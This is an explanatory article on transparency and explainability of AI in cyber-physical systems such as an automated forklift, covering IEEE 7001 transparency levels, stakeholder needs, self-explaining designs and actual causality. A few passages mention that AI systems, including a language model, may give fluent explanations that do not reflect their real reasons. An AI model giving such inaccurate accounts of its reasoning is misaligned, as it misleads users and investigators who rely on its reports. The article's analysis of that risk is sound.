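# Transparency and explainability of AI in human-centric cyber-physical systems

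## What do transparency and explainability mean for AI that acts in the physical world?

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and control physical processes in a continuing loop. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, aircraft, insulin pumps and power grids. For decades engineers wrote the control software by hand, so they could read it when something went wrong. Many newer machines also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. One example is a neural network that detects people in camera images. Engineers did not write the rule that such a network uses to tell a person from a stack of boxes, so they cannot look it up after a failure. Hoenig, Roy and colleagues (2024) judged in *Explainable AI for Cyber-Physical Systems* that most AI then used in these systems was not explainable, and that this caused serious ethical, legal and regulatory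 problems.

People who operate, supervise, certify or walk past these machines sometimes need to know why one of them acted as it did. Meeting that need is usually called transparency or explainability. What it requires in practice depends a good deal on how the machine works.

### The loop and the people in it

In 2014 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a public working group to agree on what cyber-physical systems have in common. The resulting *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) records outside experts' views, not an official NIST position, but its definition is workable. A cyber-physical system combines computation, communication, sensing and actuation (making something physical move, such as a valve or a brake) with a physical system to perform functions in which timing matters. Sensors measure the surroundings, software calculates a response,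 and actuators carry it out, usually changing the quantities that the sensors will measure next. A thermostat is about the simplest example. It switches on the heating, which warms the room and changes the next reading.

The working group required less than this for a system to qualify, only a flow of decisions and either incoming measurements or outgoing actions. But the closed loop makes explanation difficult, because the system's own earlier actions are among the causes of its latest one.

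The group at NIST lists several roles for humans in this loop: controller or partner in control, user, consumer of the output, and object that the system measures and acts upon. According to *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)*, a current funding programme of the US National Science Foundation, the two-way dependence that defines these systems often includes human participants. A cyber-physical system is human-centric when its makers design it around the people who use it, work with it or are only affected by it.

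*A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* (Damm, Hess and colleagues, 2024) describes in some detail what the human adds to a cyber-physical system. The classical model has three steps, which are sensing, planning and acting. Damm and colleagues add "beliefs" at every level, meaning the machine's internal picture of its surroundings, as distinct from the "ground truth" that an all-seeing observer would record. No machine gets a perfect picture. Radar produces ghost objects from reflections off tunnel walls, and cameras miss pedestrians in some lighting or mistake a person in an advertisement for a real one. The paper therefore sets a general requirement that the internal picture come within a set margin of the truth, after a bounded delay, for everything in the surroundings that could keep the system from its goals. The goal determines the acceptable margin and delay, and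 both must be small for an emergency brake.

The same scheme describes the person at the controls. A driver also acts on a picture of the world, which stress, fatigue or inattention can distort. That picture includes the machine itself. Damm and colleagues point to air crashes that resulted because the autopilot was not in the state the pilots believed it was in. A human-centric system therefore involves at least two pictures of the world, which may disagree with each other as well as with the facts. Telling the driver what the machine has and has not detected is one way to correct a mismatch between them while there is still time to act.

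### A forklift that does not brake

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation to protest a change to EU machinery law, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine an experienced forklift driver in a warehouse. The driver's new truck uses AI to detect imminent collisions and apply the emergency brake. A colleague walks out from behind some piled-up boxes into the truck's path, but the AI does not detect them and never applies the brake. The driver brakes by foot and stops in time. No warning explained the failure, and the driver and safety representatives have no record they could use to establish whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself.

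The story leaves open how the truck detects people and stops, but a plausible design is a chain of components. A camera records a stream of images. A person detector, which is a neural network, marks the regions of each image that resemble people and gives each a score. A tracker links these marks from one image to the next to estimate each person's direction and speed. A braking rule, perhaps a few lines of ordinary code, compares each person's path with the truck's and signals the brakes to make an emergency stop if the two are about to meet. The driver also watches the aisle and can brake at any moment. Only the detector has to be a learned component, though the tracker may be one too.

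### Five terms

| Term | Meaning | In the forklift case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Giving a person honest, relevant information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that person can use | The maker tells the warehouse, in plain words, that detection weakens in dim aisles |
| Explainability | How far a given group, in a given situation and for a given purpose, can come to understand a system's behaviour | Whether a safety representative with no training in machine learning can find out why the brake stayed off |
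| Interpretability | How far a person can follow a model's own workings directly | High for the braking rule, low for the detector |
| Traceability | The ability to reconstruct from records what a system sensed, decided and did | None, because the truck kept no record |
| Accountability | A duty to give an account of one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences | Falls on people and firms, never on the truck |

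The table's definition of transparency follows *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft standard of the engineering association IEEE. Winfield, Watson and colleagues (2022) finalized the standard as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. Under this definition, information can come from the designers as well as the machine, so a manual or a record of development decisions can count. The information must also be honest, which excludes reassuring but false messages.

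A 2019 seminar on explainability, which produced the report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), tied explanation to a target group, such as drivers or automotive engineers. Something counts as an explanation for the group only if working through it makes any representative member understand the matter. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, relax this test by defining an explanation as information that contributes to such a person's understanding, in a context and for a goal. A dashboard message that leaves the forklift driver half-informed would count as an explanation under the newer definition but not the older one. The newer definition seems closer to how people explain things to each other, a piece at a time. It is also very permissive, since a wrong explanation can leave someone feeling that they understand more, and Leue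 and colleagues propose adding correctness to the definition. They also allow one system to explain another, so a separate recorder bolted to the truck could explain what the truck did.

Other sources define these terms differently, and sometimes contradict each other. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a 2023 guide to managing the risks of AI, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reverses the last two, so that explainability concerns why and interpretability how. For Winfield and colleagues, explainability is the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025) uses transparency to cover both explainability and interpretability. According to *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), the European Commission's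 expert group on AI divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication, where communication means telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act also includes traceability and explainability in transparency.

These differences could matter to someone buying a forklift. A maker who promises "transparency" might mean a log of events, or might mean openness about how the company designed, trained, validated and deployed the system, as *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses the word. Neither would necessarily give the driver a reason in plain language. It is safer to ask who needs to know what, and for what purpose, than to rely on the word.

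Traceability is the most concrete of the five. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) calls for a log that documents the input data, the version of the algorithm and any human intervention for each decision. On the truck, that would mean the camera images, the detector's software version and the movement of the brake pedal. Such a log does not explain a decision by itself, but without it an investigator would have little except the driver's memory. According to NIST, accountability presupposes transparency. Transparency does not guarantee accountability, however, because a company could document a failure perfectly and still not have to answer to anyone.

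### The forklift and the loan

The same vocabulary applies to the truck and to a bank's model that refuses somebody a loan, since Winfield and colleagues list loan recommendation among the software-only systems that their draft covers. Explaining the loan refusal is rather different, but the difference is one of degree, because banks buy credit scores from other firms and a loan officer's judgement may lie behind a refusal.

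The applicant can read a letter of reasons, query it and apply again next month. The driver in the aisle has only a second or two to use an explanation, and the truck keeps moving while the driver reads. NIST's working group treats timing as a central concern in the design of cyber-physical systems, including the delay between a sensor's measurement and the moment when the data become available. An explanation for the driver has to fit into the time left after that delay. "Automatic braking unavailable" might help. An account of which image regions lowered the detector's score would not help in that time, so it has to wait until afterwards, when it depends on records because the scene has gone. Leue and colleagues cite work on choosing whether to explain before, during or after an event according to how much attention the recipient has to spare. The truck also cannot warn of a person it has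 not detected. At best it can warn of conditions in which it tends to miss people, such as poor light or a dirty lens, and only if its makers have identified those conditions.

The person at risk may also be a bystander, someone the system can affect who did not choose to use it. Unlike a loan applicant, who chose to apply and has a file, a reference number and an address for complaints, the colleague behind the boxes has no screen and may not know that the truck uses AI to brake. On paper, NIST's 2023 definition covers this person, since it includes people who interact with an AI system whether or not they are aware of it. But discussions of transparency can easily drift back to the person in the seat. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) suggests that in a fully automated car, transparency may not be critical for safety and may serve trust and comfort instead. That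 is plausible for a passenger who will never have to take over, but much less so for a pedestrian at the kerb, who would like to know before stepping out whether the car has detected them.

It may also be unclear whose part failed. The refusal typically comes from one bank, which can be expected to answer for it. The truck may have a camera from one firm, a detector from another and brakes from a third, all assembled by a fourth. In NIST's framework, different manufacturers are responsible for many of the subsystems, especially in large installations such as smart grids, and some behaviour arises only from the interaction of parts. Suppose, for example, that the detector finds a visible person in nine images out of ten, and that the tracker, to avoid emergency stops for phantoms, reports a person to the braking rule only after five detections in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance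 that the detector finds the person in all of the first five images is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. In roughly four cases out of ten, then, the truck needs more than five images before it brakes, although the detector and the tracker both perform exactly as their makers specified, and an engineer who examined only the detector would find nothing wrong with it.

The tracker's safeguard against phantoms is reasonable in itself. Damm and colleagues describe a similar check, which treats a video image as implausible if an object in front of a car turns from a woman into a bicycle and then into a shopping bag. They add that a human who saw this would take it as a sign of uncertainty and proceed more carefully. A tracker will slow the truck in that situation only if someone designed it to.

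Finally, much of the cause may lie outside the machine. In the loan case, most of what produced the refusal is in the file, and the bank can tell the applicant that a higher income would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the system to act differently. For the forklift, the changes that might have made a difference include a working lamp over the aisle, a lower stack of boxes and a brighter jacket. *An Overview on the Explainability of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jha, 2021) reviewed 120 articles and found that popular explanation methods usually overlook this kind of context, even though several of the articles stress its importance. This is because many of these methods divide responsibility for an output among the model's inputs. The broken lamp reached the detector only as dark pixels, so such a method can identify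 the pixels but not the lamp.

The driver is also part of the cause. After months with an automatic brake that works, a driver may watch the aisle less closely and trust the system when it is wrong, which engineers call over-reliance. The truck's good record can therefore contribute to a serious accident, and inspecting the detector's weights would not reveal this.

### Public and private accountability

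Accountability needs one party who owes an account and another who can judge it. In automated driving, responsibility may fall on governments, companies, system developers or drivers, according to *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. Accountability is public when it is owed to regulators, investigators, legislators and citizens, and private when it is owed to particular parties with a claim, such as customers, employers, insurers, suppliers and injured people who sue.

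Suppose the driver had reacted a moment later and the truck had struck the colleague. A labour inspector would want to know whether other trucks of the same model miss people in the same light, whether anyone tested for this, and whether the trucks should stay in service. The colleague's lawyer would focus on who was at fault for this collision and who pays. The employer would turn to the truck's maker, and the maker to the detector's supplier.

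One good log could serve all of them, but they have different reasons to disclose or withhold it. A confidential settlement can satisfy the injured colleague while the operators of every other warehouse with the same truck learn nothing. The supplier may regard its detector as a trade secret, and NIST advises that transparency and accountability measures should consider the need to protect proprietary information.

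Without any log, people are likely to blame the driver, the one cause that everybody could see. Ståhl and Romani insist that responsibility must stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology. That leaves open who has to keep the evidence, who may see it and in how much detail, and who decides when an injured worker, a regulator and a supplier want different things done with it.

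## Who needs explanations, and what does each person need?

If the forklift in the warehouse had logged the near miss as "no person detected", the driver could conclude that the brake is unreliable in that aisle, and an engineer at the detector's supplier would know where to start looking. But a labour inspector, who has to find out whether other trucks of the same model also miss people, would learn almost nothing from the entry.

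### Of what, for whom, where and why

The definition of an explanation by Leue and colleagues, introduced earlier, allows for this dependence. In their definition, an explanation is always of something, for a group of people, in a context and for a goal. Leue and colleagues compared four older definitions, none of which had all four parts, and derived their own from three of them. Of these three, the definition by Köhl and colleagues specified a group and a context, Chazette's a single addressee and a context, and the one by Schwammberger and colleagues a group and a goal. The fourth, by Bersani and colleagues, specified only a group.

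A representative has the background knowledge and mental capacity typical of a group's members, so a designer can tailor explanations to that representative rather than to each forklift driver. But the designer may then overlook drivers who read the display's language poorly, unless someone defines a separate group for them.

The same person can need different explanations of the same event, depending on their goal. On the morning after the near miss, the driver wants to know whether to trust the brake that day. At a disciplinary hearing a month later, the driver wants to show that the truck was at fault.

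Leue and colleagues distinguish the context in which an event happens from the context in which its explanation arrives. In their example, a man gives up on a smart coffee machine and later learns from an app that it was still cleaning itself. They also imagine a traffic management system with two users. A passenger in a self-driving car receives an unprompted message that roadworks have made another route faster. An ambulance driver asks for the quickest safe way through a junction and gets a route on the vehicle's map, along with live images of the junction so the driver can check the advice before acting on it. Both cases are invented, and Leue and colleagues concede that so few examples cannot cover everything an explainable system might need.

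They also distinguish stakeholders, meaning everyone with an interest in a system, from addressees, who receive its explanations. For example, the colleague behind the boxes is a stakeholder but not an addressee.

### Five groups and a scale from 0 to 5

The definition does not specify which groups to consider. IEEE 7001, the transparency standard, lists five. Winfield and colleagues' 2021 paper on the draft, P7001, describes two groups of non-experts (users, and the wider public including bystanders) and three of experts (safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses).

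Users need a simple way to find out what the machine is doing and why, so that they can predict what it will do. Someone living with a care robot might ask what it would do if they fell. The public needs to understand the basics of such machines in order to share space with them and argue about which ones are acceptable. Level 1 for the public requires that people are unlikely to mistake the machine for anything else and that it identifies itself when an interaction begins. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects.

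Certifiers need evidence that the maker built the system correctly and that it was the right system to build. At higher levels they may need the source code, the materials to repeat the tests, and details of where the training data came from. Investigators need to reconstruct what happened around the machine and, ideally, inside it. Lawyers and expert witnesses use all of this and evidence about the company, such as whether it assessed the ethical risks of its product.

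Each group has its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most that the drafters thought achievable. An assessor checks only whether the feature for a given level is demonstrably present. The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed machine of the time would already have, and deliberately put some higher levels beyond the state of the art. Their paper gives abbreviated definitions for robots for two of the groups:

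| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
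| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and also contains high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also contains the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. The reasons for a decision are of little use to an investigator who cannot see the decision or the sensor readings behind it. The users' levels are alternative ways of informing someone, so a designer may supply a simulation, a manual or both. An assessment therefore has to list every user level that a robot meets, because a buyer could not tell from "level 4" alone whether there is a manual.

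A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for only one group, so a decent user manual would be enough. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare claim of compliance would mislead, and they require a statement of the level reached for each group.

### A vacuum cleaner for a hospital

Winfield and colleagues show how a maker might choose levels by inventing a company, nextVac, which sells household robot vacuum cleaners and wants to make one for hospitals, clinics and care homes. Its staff visit such places and talk to healthcare workers, facilities managers and cleaning contractors, but not to patients. They then write a transparency specification, followed by a product specification, and assess the ethical risks using the British standard BS 8611. They repeat the process until the design is satisfactory.

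For users, nextVac chooses levels 1 and 2, which it meets with a manual on use and maintenance and an interactive online guide. It omits the "why" and "what if" functions because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. For the public, it also chooses levels 1 and 2. The robot looks like a machine, physical cues show where its sensors are, and the company publishes what data the robot stores. Certifiers get level 3, which includes a simulation of the robot and descriptions of the system and its validation. Lawyers get level 4, with a quality management certificate, an ethical risk assessment, governance processes and an audit trail for all of them.

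For investigators, nextVac stops at level 3. The log contains the robot's high-level decisions without the reasons, on the grounds that the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Requiring a written justification is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because anyone can see when it no longer applies. If a later model used a neural network to detect people, for example, "does not learn" would no longer justify omitting the reasons.

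The example also contains a conflict that the paper does not discuss. NextVac promises that the log will hold no personal data. But the investigators' levels are cumulative, so a level 3 robot must also record its surroundings for playback, and in a hospital corridor these include patients. Ordinary video would break the promise, but a robot that recorded only distances to obstacles might satisfy both demands.

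Someone must also be responsible for reading the log. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) points out that Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigates accidents in workplaces, which arguably include hospitals and care homes, but that no agency investigates robot accidents in private homes. If nextVac fitted the same recorder to its household model, it would record the evidence, but no official would collect it.

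### The published standard and its use

IEEE accepted the finished standard by Winfield and colleagues on 8 December 2021 and published it on 4 March 2022. It kept the five groups and the five levels for each, according to *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, an announcement by IEEE's standards arm. IEEE describes the standard as an "umbrella" from which standards for particular fields might develop, and it gives no advice on designing transparency into a product. It covers how subsystems within a machine interact, so the forklift's detector and tracker fall within its scope, but it excludes the transparency of one system to another.

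The 2021 paper left the top user level undefined, but Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise it as continuous explanation that adapts to the user's information needs and context. They also criticise the standard for not checking whether an explanation matches the system's actual reasons. The draft's definition of transparency requires honesty, but the test for level 3 is whether a "why" function exists.

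This matters more now than in 2021, when Winfield and colleagues considered such functions beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have made fluent answers easy to produce. Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for a city visit and explain its choices, expecting it to do poorly. It handled a wide range of questions well, but they found no information on whether anyone had taken steps to make the explanations reflect the real reasons. They also assessed a service robot whose planning software logs what it did and why. Its explanations are reliable, but developers have to extract them by hand, which a person waiting for the robot to bring coffee cannot do.

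The drafters struggled to foresee what some groups would want transparency for, which made it hard to decide what to require and how to test it. They were unsure whether a neural network counts as transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand its behaviour. They also worried that explanations might make people overconfident. They went ahead partly because an assessment that exposes gaps in a learning system is useful even if nobody can yet fill them.

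There is little evidence that makers use IEEE 7001. The clearest application is in a research experiment. In *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) measured the emotional reactions of 146 people shopping in a mock hardware store with a robot as the sales assistant. In the "transparency" condition, one of five, the team put up explanatory signs based on the standard. In every condition, however, a hidden operator chose what the robot said. The experiment shows that researchers can turn part of the standard into shop signs, but it provides little evidence about machines that make their own decisions.

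*Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, by McGinn, Scott and colleagues, applied BS 8611 to a robot intended for real hospitals. Winfield and colleagues say this kind of risk assessment should guide the choice of levels, though it is not itself a choice of levels. In 2021 there was no general standard for robot logs, so most robots could not reach level 3 for investigators. In 2022, Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* announced a draft standard.

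### What people ask for

A working group drew up the five categories and their needs, but researchers have also shown explanations to the people who would use them. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), air traffic controllers thought aloud while watching two software agents direct aircraft in a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules and plans one instruction at a time, while Falcon calculates plans for many aircraft together. For each selected aircraft, the display circled the "relevant" ones, meaning those that might come too close to it. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. Falcon's display also showed the agent's full plans.

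The circles let the controllers spot mistakes. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the second was only 12 knots faster, a difference one controller called "basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles. But the controllers could not work out why Hawk kept steering another aircraft that they would have returned to its own navigation. They liked seeing Falcon's complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret". One controller described growing more negative each time an agent failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft.

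These findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part. The team had also chosen the circles and plans after talking to controllers, so the study cannot show whether some other display would have worked better. Still, the controllers wanted to know whether the agent had noticed the right traffic and was doing what a competent colleague would do, and they said little about how the algorithm worked. Neither agent was a neural network, so an expert can be baffled even by a program whose rules an engineer could read line by line.

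People who have no professional standard to judge by may ask for something else. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collected 1,893 questions that 100 people would want to ask a household robot after being shown situations involving one. Much of the research on explainable robots concentrates on "why" questions, but the participants also asked about simple details of what the robot was doing and about what it would do in hypothetical situations. They asked less often about how it would handle difficult scenarios and make sure it behaved correctly, but they ranked those questions as the most important. Novices asked different questions from people with more experience of robots.

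On the IEEE scale, many of those important questions belong at user level 4, one step above "why did you just do that?". The user levels are not cumulative, so a company could start with these questions instead of working its way up the scale and reaching them late. However, the participants were responding to depicted situations, and people who had lived with a robot for six months might well ask about other things.

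Interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, which Winikoff and colleagues summarise, cast some doubt on the idea of fixed groups. The interviewees had different roles but regularly took others' viewpoints. They wanted to know about a system's limitations and edge cases, the unusual situations in which it might fail, and they valued access to its developers and to practitioners they trusted. Winikoff and colleagues therefore do not sort their own scoresheet by group.

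Other sources divide people into broader groups. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 236 articles, 48 of them in depth, with air traffic control in mind. It found two main groups, developers, who need information about a model's internal operations, and end users, who need information about its results or behaviour. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), the European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes explainability for developers, for end users, and for governance and maintenance after operation. Neither list includes bystanders, which is a point in favour of the IEEE scheme.

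Even within a single group, a robot could have every feature on the IEEE list and still seem opaque to the person in front of it. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) proposes a questionnaire scale for how transparent people perceive a robot to be, partly because laypeople may not understand the word "transparency" as researchers do. A robot could also seem clear while giving false reasons, so a questionnaire cannot replace the other checks.

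### People at the edge of the scheme

Some people, such as workers supervised by an automated system, fit awkwardly into the five groups. A forklift driver is a user of the truck but may also be a subject of its records, since an investigator's log at level 2 contains the user's commands. An employer could use the same data to see who brakes late or takes long breaks. The driver then needs to know what the truck records, who reads it and how to dispute a conclusion. A "why did you just do that?" button provides none of this information. Winfield and Studley list a separate IEEE standard, 7005, on how employers handle data, alongside 7001.

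Patients can also need explanations. Winikoff and colleagues note that the end users in the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system are clinicians. With an automated insulin pump, the patient is both the user and the physical process under control, since the pump measures glucose and delivers insulin, which changes the next measurement. The patient would want to know the pump's current glucose estimate, what it is about to do and whether its sensor is working. But they may be asleep, or confused by low blood sugar, when the explanation matters most. A parent or partner may then need it instead, which means sharing the patient's health information with them.

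Maintenance engineers hardly appear as beneficiaries. Winfield and colleagues use the engineer who repairs a robot as an example of someone who needs more understanding than a naive user, yet none of the five groups is for engineers. The paper instead lists maintainers among the people expected to apply the standard. Engineers typically need to know which part to clean, recalibrate or replace, and they may not learn this from a plain-language reason or a courtroom audit trail. Leue and colleagues, however, treat maintenance workers as a separate target group.

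Insurers' needs are covered mainly under the lawyers' group, where experts may need evidence to determine a settlement. IEEE's description of the published standard also mentions insurance as a reason to establish who is responsible. But insurers have to set prices before anything goes wrong. For that, knowing how often this model of truck fails to detect people, and in what conditions, is more useful than knowing why one collision happened.

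### Where the needs clash

Detail that helps an investigator can overload a driver. The log of the forklift's near miss might contain hundreds of detection scores, and displaying them in the cab would take the driver's eyes off the aisle. The IEEE scheme avoids some of this problem by setting each group's level independently, so a machine can record a lot and display little. Timing can also help, and for air traffic control, Theis and colleagues recommend giving information when no aircraft are in conflict and the workload is lower.

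Another approach is to give a short answer first and more detail only on request. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) recommends this after a study of software that rated pieces of writing. Some users saw only an overall rating until they clicked a button that highlighted each word's contribution to it. One of them then wanted to know whether the highlighted words were clickable too. The method suits people who have time to explore the details, such as a safety representative reviewing last week's incidents. It is much less useful to a driver when a partly automated car is handing back control, which is a moment when *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* describes transparency as necessary. That driver may have time for only one message, so the designer has to choose it well.

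Privacy and security also limit how much a system should explain. Winfield and colleagues discuss a fictional robot teddy bear whose explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. They also note that secrecy is often a first line of defence against attackers, so a detailed explanation that helps a certifier could also help an intruder.

The drafters also disagreed about whether to supply raw records or explanations. Most users can't use raw records, but an explanation is the system's interpretation of events and can introduce errors or bias. An investigator who received only the explanation might repeat its mistakes, and would want the sensor readings as well.

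## How can a physical system explain its own behaviour?

To turn the forklift's records into an explanation, software would have to relate the detector's score to the braking rule, the truck's speed and the light in the aisle. It would also have to recognise when somebody wants one. Researchers have been proposing designs for such software for more than a decade but have built only a few.

### Explaining a system and explaining a model

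Suppose an engineer examines only the forklift's detector and finds that it gave the colleague in the aisle a score of 0.42. Methods of varying reliability can estimate which parts of the image lowered the score. In a program that sorts holiday photos, the same score would only leave one picture untagged. It mattered on the truck because the braking rule ignored scores below 0.5, and because the truck needed a certain distance to stop at the speed it was travelling.

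Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, similarly distinguish explainable AI, which gives insight into a model, from self-explaining systems, which account for what the whole machine did and may not need to look inside the model. They require an explanation of behaviour to contain the circumstances, at least one reason and the behaviour that followed. A ranking of the inputs that influenced a score therefore does not qualify, nor does an image with the important regions coloured in, since the viewer still has to work out how those regions led to the outcome. They define self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at run time. They count analysis well after a failure as run time, and they allow an add-on component to do the explaining.

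Movement also makes a system's behaviour harder to explain. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, receives its whole input at once, whereas a driverless car senses its surroundings piece by piece, and its own steering partly determines what it senses next. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) shows how methods designed for classifiers can go wrong here. An obstacle at the far end of a track cannot help to explain a crash near the start, because the car never sensed it. The analyst must also define the outcome carefully. If the car hits a different obstacle once the first is removed from a simulation, it has still failed, but this is not the crash that needed explaining. Requiring the same path would be too strict, because almost any change alters the path a little. Elimelech and colleagues let the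 analyst decide which failures count as the same, and in their own tests they group crashes by the obstacle that the car hit.

### Monitor, analyse, build, explain

*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposes MAB-EX, a design for machines that answer questions about their past, present and future behaviour. Much of the later work cites or extends it. MAB-EX adapts an IBM scheme in which software monitors a system, analyses whether it needs to change, plans the change and executes it. It keeps the monitoring and analysis but replaces the last two steps with building an explanation and delivering it. The last column of this table applies MAB-EX to the forklift.

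| Step | Takes in | Produces | On the forklift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | Sensor data, the controller's commands, the user's actions, earlier explanations | A running history | Detection scores, speed, brake signals, pedal movements |
| Analyse | The history and any question from a person | A finding that some behaviour needs explaining | The driver braked hard, but the truck had not |
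| Build | The behaviour in question and a model of the system | Likely causes, in an intermediate format | The score stayed below the threshold until the truck was close |
| Explain | Those causes and a model of the recipient | A message that the recipient can use | A sentence for the driver, a list of scores for the supplier |

The analysis step can find a need for explanation in two ways. Someone may request one, as when a passenger asks why the car is leaving the motorway. Or the software may detect a departure from earlier behaviour, such as irregular sensor readings, contradictory commands or a sudden change in how the user operates the machine.

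The forklift is a hard case for this step. The truck detected nobody and did not brake, just as it would in an empty aisle. The only unusual event was that the driver braked. A designer could therefore treat hard braking by the driver, without automatic braking, as a sign that something needs explaining. But that would also flag every hard stop for a fallen carton. And if the truck narrowly missed somebody whom neither the driver nor the detector had noticed, nothing would trigger an explanation.

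Blumreiter and colleagues consider building the explanation the greatest challenge. This requires an explanation model, which connects events to the system's reactions. Their example is a driver-assistance system at roadworks, where cars register with a controller and wait for permission to enter a narrow stretch of road. One driver has to stop even though the roadworks are in the opposite lane and the road ahead looks clear.

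An explanation model can be a tree with "vehicle stops" at its root. Each branch is a possible reason, with a condition that the software checks against its data and a ready-made sentence that it displays if the condition holds. Branches further down give more detail. Engineers have already used such trees for autonomous underwater vehicles. A tree only reads the system's variables, so engineers can add one to an existing machine with little or no change. However, someone who knows the machine has to draw the tree by hand and think of every event in advance.

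Blumreiter and colleagues sketch an alternative that uses executable scenarios, short rules about the messages that cars and the controller exchange. Each rule has a note explaining its purpose. When the controller refuses a car entry, the software collects the notes from the rules that applied and tells the driver that another car is coming through and that a priority vehicle has registered. If the driver asks why there is a priority vehicle, the software searches back to the moment when, for example, an ambulance registered. The software could also run the rules forward to answer "When will I be allowed to pass?"

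A tree for "truck did not brake" would need a branch for "person present, but score too low". The truck cannot check that condition at the time, because if it could detect the person, it would brake. It can check later, once it has come close enough for the score to pass the threshold, by looking up the scores for the same part of the scene a second earlier. A self-explanation can therefore include information that the braking system lacked when it had to decide.

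The final step requires a model of the recipient, so that the system can present the same fact differently to different people. In an example from *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, a navigation system routes a driver off the motorway to avoid an accident. It could show the accident to an engineer in the log of traffic messages and to the driver with a symbol on the map.

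Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, use a notation for what such a message should achieve. A person has a model M of how the system works and beliefs B about the present situation, and observes something, T, that does not follow from them. An explanation X is information that closes the gap:

M, B + X ⊨ T

The symbol ⊨ means that the left side accounts for the right side. The forklift driver believes the truck brakes for people in its path, but has just seen it fail to brake for someone. A suitable X would be "In this light, the truck recognises people only within 2 metres". If X contradicts something the driver believed about the aisle, X replaces that belief.

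Dominik and Drechsler derive explanations from specifications written as scenarios, in the form "given this situation, when this happens, then the system does that". This works for any behaviour that someone has specified. For example, an engineer might well have specified that the truck brakes when the detector reports a person in the truck's path. But nobody specified that the detector should give a person in a dim aisle a score of 0.42, because that score came from training. They demonstrate the method on a computer processor, where this problem does not arise.

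### What counts as a cause

Trees and scenarios include only the causes that an engineer has written into them. To find others, an analyst needs a test for whether something was a cause. The simplest is the but-for test, which Elimelech and colleagues attribute to the philosopher David Lewis. Under this test, A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A.

The but-for test fails in two well-known examples. In the first, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so by the test her throw was not a cause. In the second, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest. Either match would have been enough to start the fire, so by the test neither match caused it.

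*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) defines an "actual cause" in a way intended to deal with such cases. The definition uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each variable that depends on others. The remaining variables get their values from outside the model. For the forklift, these might be the light, the detection threshold, the forklift's speed and the person's position. Equations determine the detector's score, the distance at which the forklift detects the person, the distance it needs to stop, and whether it hits them. To test a possible cause, the analyst sets one or more variables to different values and recalculates everything that depends on them.

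In simplified form, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing those facts, and nothing else, would have changed the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set would have been enough.

The two matches meet these conditions as a pair, so each is part of a cause. For Suzy, the full definition lets the analyst keep some other facts as they were, including that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If that fact stays fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

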